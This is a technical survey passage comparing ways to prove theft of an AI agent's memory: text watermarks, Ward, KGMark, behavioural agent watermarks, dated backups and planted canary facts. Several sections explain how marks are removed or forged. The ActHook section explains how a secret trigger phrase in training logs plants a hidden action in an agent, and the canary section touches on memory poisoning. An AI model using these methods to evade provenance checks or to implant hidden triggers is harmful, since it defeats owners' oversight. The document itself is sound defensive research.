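Rewording is generally an effective attack on text watermarks. *MarkSec* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared removal attacks, counting one as successful only if the text stayed good. On web text, the best average result came from prompting a language model to rewrite the whole passage. In the paper's forgery tests, the detector accepted 98% to 100% of the strongest method's texts as watermarked, though only 47% to 64% also met the quality standard. That method needed to query the marked model and see its token scores, but another method in the comparison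 learns from collected samples, and a stolen memory would supply some.

*WorldMark* sounds closer to the problem because it uses an agent-style memory graph. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *WorldMark*, retrieve facts related to the prompt and give each position in the new text a score $s$ for how closely the likely next words relate to those facts. They then multiply the watermark's strength by

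$$\mu = (1 - \beta_p s)\big(1 + \beta_d(1 - s)\big)$$

With both constants at 0.5, the strength falls by half where $s = 1$ and rises by half where $s = 0$. This adjustment is meant to leave factual words alone and mark the freer wording around them. It raised detection after an attack that replaced 30% of words with synonyms. At a 1% false-positive rate, detection rose from 90.0% to 95.0% for one watermark and by one to three percentage points for two others.

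However, WorldMark marks the text a model generates, not the memory it reads, so a thief who connects the memory to another model gets unmarked text. The method would also work poorly with Graphiti, which reduces a sentence about Dave to "Dave LIKES photography". This keeps the factual words, where the mark is weakest, and discards the rest. Xiao and colleagues note that nobody has systematically studied whether watermarks survive this kind of extraction.

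### Questioning a service that hides its files

When a service looks up documents to answer questions, some of their wording can carry over into the answers. *Ward* (Jovanović, Staab and colleagues, 2024) uses this to test whether a service has taken somebody's documents. The owner rewrites each document with a model that adds a red-green watermark, publishes only the rewritten versions, and later asks the suspect service an ordinary question about each one.

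A single answer usually holds too little of the mark, so Ward scores all the answers together. To reach $z = 4$, the share of green tokens has to be at least

$$\gamma + 4\sqrt{\frac{\gamma(1-\gamma)}{T}}$$

With $\gamma = 25\%$, detecting the mark in one 400-token answer requires 33.7% of the tokens to be green. For a hundred such answers pooled together, the requirement drops to 25.9%, so the mark can lose almost all its strength passing through the service and still be detectable.

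Ward counts a repeated phrase only once, to avoid counting the same evidence many times. The test questions must also not contain the watermark, because a service may echo a question's wording. When Jovanović and colleagues used marked questions, or questions written from the marked documents, false positives rose drastically.

In tests on invented news articles, written in groups of four that shared most of their facts, Ward often detected every case of misuse and produced no false positives. FACTS, a method that uses no watermark, relies on a question that only one document should answer. It worked well when each fact appeared in one document but became very unreliable when several documents shared the facts.

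An agent that searches its notes before answering works in much the same way, so Ward could in principle detect a stolen memory through chat alone. The signal would be much weaker, though, because Ward's articles ran to 500–1,000 words, while an A-MEM description is one sentence stored beside the user's own unmarked message. Memory agents also often give answers as short as "photography". A thief could remove the mark by rewording the notes before loading them.

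FACTS might do better on private memories than it did on news, since few other documents mention Dave's hobby. But Dave could have told another assistant about it himself, so a correct answer wouldn't prove theft.

### A mark across a whole graph

*KGMark* (Peng, Lu and colleagues, 2025), the graph watermark that Zhang and colleagues compared with MemMark, spreads one signal over an entire knowledge graph instead of marking individual choices. It first compresses the graph's embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing its contents, into a smaller array. A diffusion model turns random noise into data in many small steps, and KGMark runs one backwards to estimate the noise $Z$ that would have produced this graph.

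The mark goes into that noise. KGMark applies a Fourier transform $F$, which re-expresses the array as a sum of waves, and replaces some of the values with those of a secret signature $S$:

$$\Delta = F(Z)\,(1 - M) + F(S)\,M$$

The mask $M$ is 1 where the signature goes and 0 elsewhere. KGMark then reverses the transform, runs the diffusion model forwards and decodes a marked graph. A training step chooses a mask that disturbs this particular graph as little as possible.

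To check a suspect graph, the owner compresses it, runs the diffusion model backwards again, and compares the values under the mask with the signature. Small differences indicate a mark. The published test statistic divides the sum of squared differences by their average, which gives the number of masked positions for every graph. This is probably a misprint, and the intended formula takes the variance from another source.

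Peng and colleagues report an AUC of up to 0.99, meaning that a marked graph outscores an unmarked one up to 99% of the time. After edits such as deleting facts or altering relations, the AUC was around 0.95. These are good results for sorting graphs, but AUC doesn't measure how often an accusation would be wrong at a strict threshold. Verification also tries every candidate mask, which raises the chance of a false match. If each customer's graph has its own mask, a company with 10,000 customers and a one-in-a-million error rate per mask would wrongly match about 1% of innocent graphs.

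Renaming or reordering the entities shouldn't break the mark, because KGMark first sorts them by their number of connections. It also embeds the signature redundantly to withstand other edits. An agent's memory is harder to mark because it grows with every conversation. Each new fact changes the connection counts and can change the sorted order, so the owner might have to mark the graph repeatedly. KGMark would suit an owner who hands a finished graph to a contractor better than one whose agent keeps adding to it.

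If the mark is mainly in the embeddings, a simpler attack is to replace them with new ones computed from the text of the facts, which Graphiti also stores. KGMark also can't trace a stolen copy that is available only through a chat service, because the verifier needs the graph itself.

### Marks in what an agent does

Behavioural watermarks differ mainly in the theft they were built for.

AgentWM is designed to detect theft by imitation, in which someone queries an agent many times and trains a new model on the actions it reports. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) showed in *On Protecting Agentic Systems’ Intellectual Property via Watermarking* that this kind of theft works. Their imitation passed 65.2% of tasks, compared with 68.7% for the original and 41.8% for the same base model without the stolen data. The mark consists of preferences between equivalent ways of doing something, such as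 moving a file in one step or copying it and deleting the original. Each customer sees a different set of preferences. To check a suspect model, the owner gives it private test questions and looks for these preferences in its answers. AgentWM distinguished imitations from unrelated models without error and identified the right customer 92% to 100% of the time under suitable settings.

*Watermarking LLM Agent Trajectories* (Meng, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes ActHook, a method for tracing stolen training logs. ActHook marks 5% of the logs by adding a secret phrase to the task prompt and a harmless extra action, such as checking that a new file exists. A model trained on the logs learns to associate the phrase with the action. The owner then gives the suspect agent tasks with and without the phrase and compares how often the extra action appears. The average AUC was 94.3% on a seven-billion-parameter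 model. Paraphrasing the logs with a language model before training often made little difference, but for one mark in software tasks it cut the AUC from 94.2% to 56.0%, close to guessing.

In a system with many agents, one agent often decides which of the others handles each job. *Decision Uncertainty-Oriented Watermarking (DUOW)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) marks those decisions so that a copy of the deciding agent inherits the mark. Checking for the mark requires the log of which agent got each job.

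SeqWM and TrajMark are designed to identify the source of an action log. SeqWM uses the last three actions and the key to make some next actions more likely. An and colleagues detected the mark with three models on three benchmarks. Eight of the nine results had a $p$-value of 0.001, about the lowest their test can give, and the ninth had a $p$-value of 0.010, right at their threshold.

TrajMark's key selects about 30% of filenames, and the way the coding agent first reads each selected file encodes one equation about the owner identifier. Zeng and colleagues require at least ten usable filenames before they accept a match, so the verifier pools several logs. The agents solved 26.9% of tasks with the full system and 26.3% without it, so the mark did not obviously hurt performance. But a copied log remains valid evidence for its original owner wherever it turns up, and the mark doesn't tie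 the log to a particular user or session.

*LoRo-Mark* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the case where a reseller puts a new front end on somebody else's running agent. The owner sends a request that looks ordinary but hides an authentication code in details such as a date or a budget. The agent's program recognises the code and performs a sequence of actions that encodes a 104-bit message three times. The agent handles other requests normally, and none of 10,000 ordinary requests triggered the sequence.

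With 64 possible actions at each step, the sequence takes 52 steps. The owner could read the message from the first 18 steps, which contain one complete copy. Replacing actions did more harm. Recovery fell to 88% when a tenth of the actions were replaced and to 34% when a fifth were. Repeating the message seven times raised the 34% to 91% but required 122 steps. A reseller could defeat the check by showing customers only the final answer.

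None of these marks is in the agent's memory. A memory file performs no actions, so an owner who has only the file cannot test for them. If a thief connects the memory to a different agent, that agent acts according to its own model and program. Without AgentWM's preferences, ActHook's training or LoRo-Mark's program, it is unlikely to show the mark. The same is true of AgentMark, AgentAnchor and TRACE, which Gao and colleagues designed to read only the log of actions and observations.

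Agents that save successful sequences of tool calls as notes may be an exception. Another agent that follows those notes could repeat the marked choices, and the owner might detect them through the service. AgentWM edits the list of actions on its way to the customer, after the agent has acted, so the owner would have to store the edited list in memory for this to work.

### The case for a backup

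The owner could copy the memory to separate storage every night and have a timestamping service sign a hash of each copy. If a suspect file turns up, the owner can compare it with the saved copies. Hundreds of identical sentences about Dave, with the same links and times, would be hard to explain innocently, and the signed date shows which copy existed first.

This comparison uses much more evidence than MemMark does. Suppose the accused person says that an unrelated agent happened to process the same conversation. MemMark's wording decisions averaged 1.26 bits of entropy, so 465 of them hold nearly 590 bits, compared with 40 in the payload. The probability that an independent run would reproduce all the same descriptions is therefore around $2^{-590}$. The probabilities from the models probably exaggerate this variety, but even a tenth of the entropy would be 59 bits. An owner with a backup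 can therefore recognise the agent's memory from its ordinary choices, without a key.

A backup, like any full outside record, also works if the thief has deleted the sidecars or rebuilt the memories. If the thief has also reworded the original messages, the matching facts are weaker evidence, because Dave may have told the same story elsewhere.

Storage space is a weak objection, since the text of a few hundred notes takes up little of it. MemMark's sidecars may take up more, because they store the rejected candidates for every choice.

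An owner who doesn't want to keep the text can keep hashes instead. Each note needs its own hash, because a single hash of the whole file would stop matching after any edit. The owner can timestamp all the hashes together through a Merkle root, as with MemMark's records, and later reveal only the notes that match. Each hash should include a random number, or an outsider could test guesses such as "Dave likes photography". The method works only for notes that haven't been changed.

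### Planting a false memory

The owner cannot compare a backup or a list of hashes with files on somebody else's server. The owner can question the service about facts in the backup, but, as with FACTS, the service may have learned them legitimately. An invented fact avoids this problem because it has only one source.

The owner could add a note saying that Marta Quill, an invented person, has a dog called Biscuit, after picking the dog's name at random from a list of 100. A service without the stolen memory would guess the name at most 1% of the time. With ten such entries, an innocent service would guess four or more correctly in about two of every million tests. The owner should timestamp a hash of the entries before any dispute to show that they didn't choose the facts afterwards.

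These entries, often called canaries, are hard to remove because the mark is the content itself. Dave's assistant would still have the fact about Biscuit in its memory after a thief changed the model, deleted the sidecars or reworded every note. If the owner also plants the original message, the fact would survive a rebuild. Using a different dog name in each recipient's copy could identify a leaker, though recipients could again find the differences by comparing copies.

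A careful thief could look for facts that nothing else in the memory supports, but an agent's memory contains many isolated remarks, and deleting them all would lose real information. Getting access may be the larger obstacle, because a service with many users normally searches only the memory of the person asking. The owner could therefore test a shared store, such as a support agent's notes on past cases, but not a copy the thief uses privately.

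The test also needs a neutral person with a new account. Otherwise, the owner could tell the service about Biscuit and then claim to have found the fact there. As with MemMark, somebody who lawfully moves their memories to a new assistant will take the canaries along.

Canaries can also mislead the owner's agent. In A-MEM, a false note may prompt the model to rewrite neighbouring notes, which would spread the false information into real memories. The owner could use a separate machine to filter the canaries out of linking and search. If the filter list were kept in the agent's folder instead, a thief could use it to find and delete every canary. Users should know about the canaries, especially if their assistant keeps medical or financial notes. A planted fact is safer than a planted instruction, which would work like the memory poisoning that Louck studied.

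### When a key is still useful

A keyed mark is most useful to a company whose agents run on customers' own computers. If the memories never leave those computers, the company has no backup to compare with a file it finds, but it can still check the file for a mark using only the key. The same is true if the company has to delete a customer's data, including backups, at the customer's request. A key is also much easier to protect for years than a growing archive, and the mark covers notes written since the last backup.

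MemMark could help this company only if the sidecars survive, and then the signed anchor may already name the customer. A text watermark in the notes looks more useful because it needs no sidecar. The company could give each customer a different key and test the notes against every key. With 10,000 customers, a score of 12 would still be overwhelming evidence. If the thief had reworded most of the notes and the score were only 3, about 13 wrong keys would be expected to score at least that high by chance.

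An owner who can keep backups might also use canaries, since the backup identifies a file and the canaries can identify a service. The table compares the options.

| Method | Evidence the owner needs | Theft covered | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text watermark in notes | Memory file | Copied notes | Rewording every note |
| Ward | Many long answers | Documents used by a service | Short answers or reworded documents |
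| KGMark | Whole graph | Copied graph | Growth of the graph, recomputed embeddings |
| AgentWM | Suspect agent's actions | Training on reported actions | Mark is not in the memory |
| ActHook | Actions with and without a secret phrase | Training on stolen logs | Mark is not in the memory |
| SeqWM | Action log | Reuse of an agent or its logs | Mark is not in the memory |
| TrajMark | Several coding logs | Reuse of logs | Only 64 identifiers |
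| LoRo-Mark | Visible actions of a running agent | Resold agent | Reseller can hide the actions |
| Dated backup | Memory file | Copied or rebuilt memory | Owner must keep the contents |
| Dated hashes of notes | Memory file | Unchanged notes | Any edit breaks the match |
| Planted false entries | Memory file or answers | Copied or rebuilt memory | False facts in the owner's own agent |
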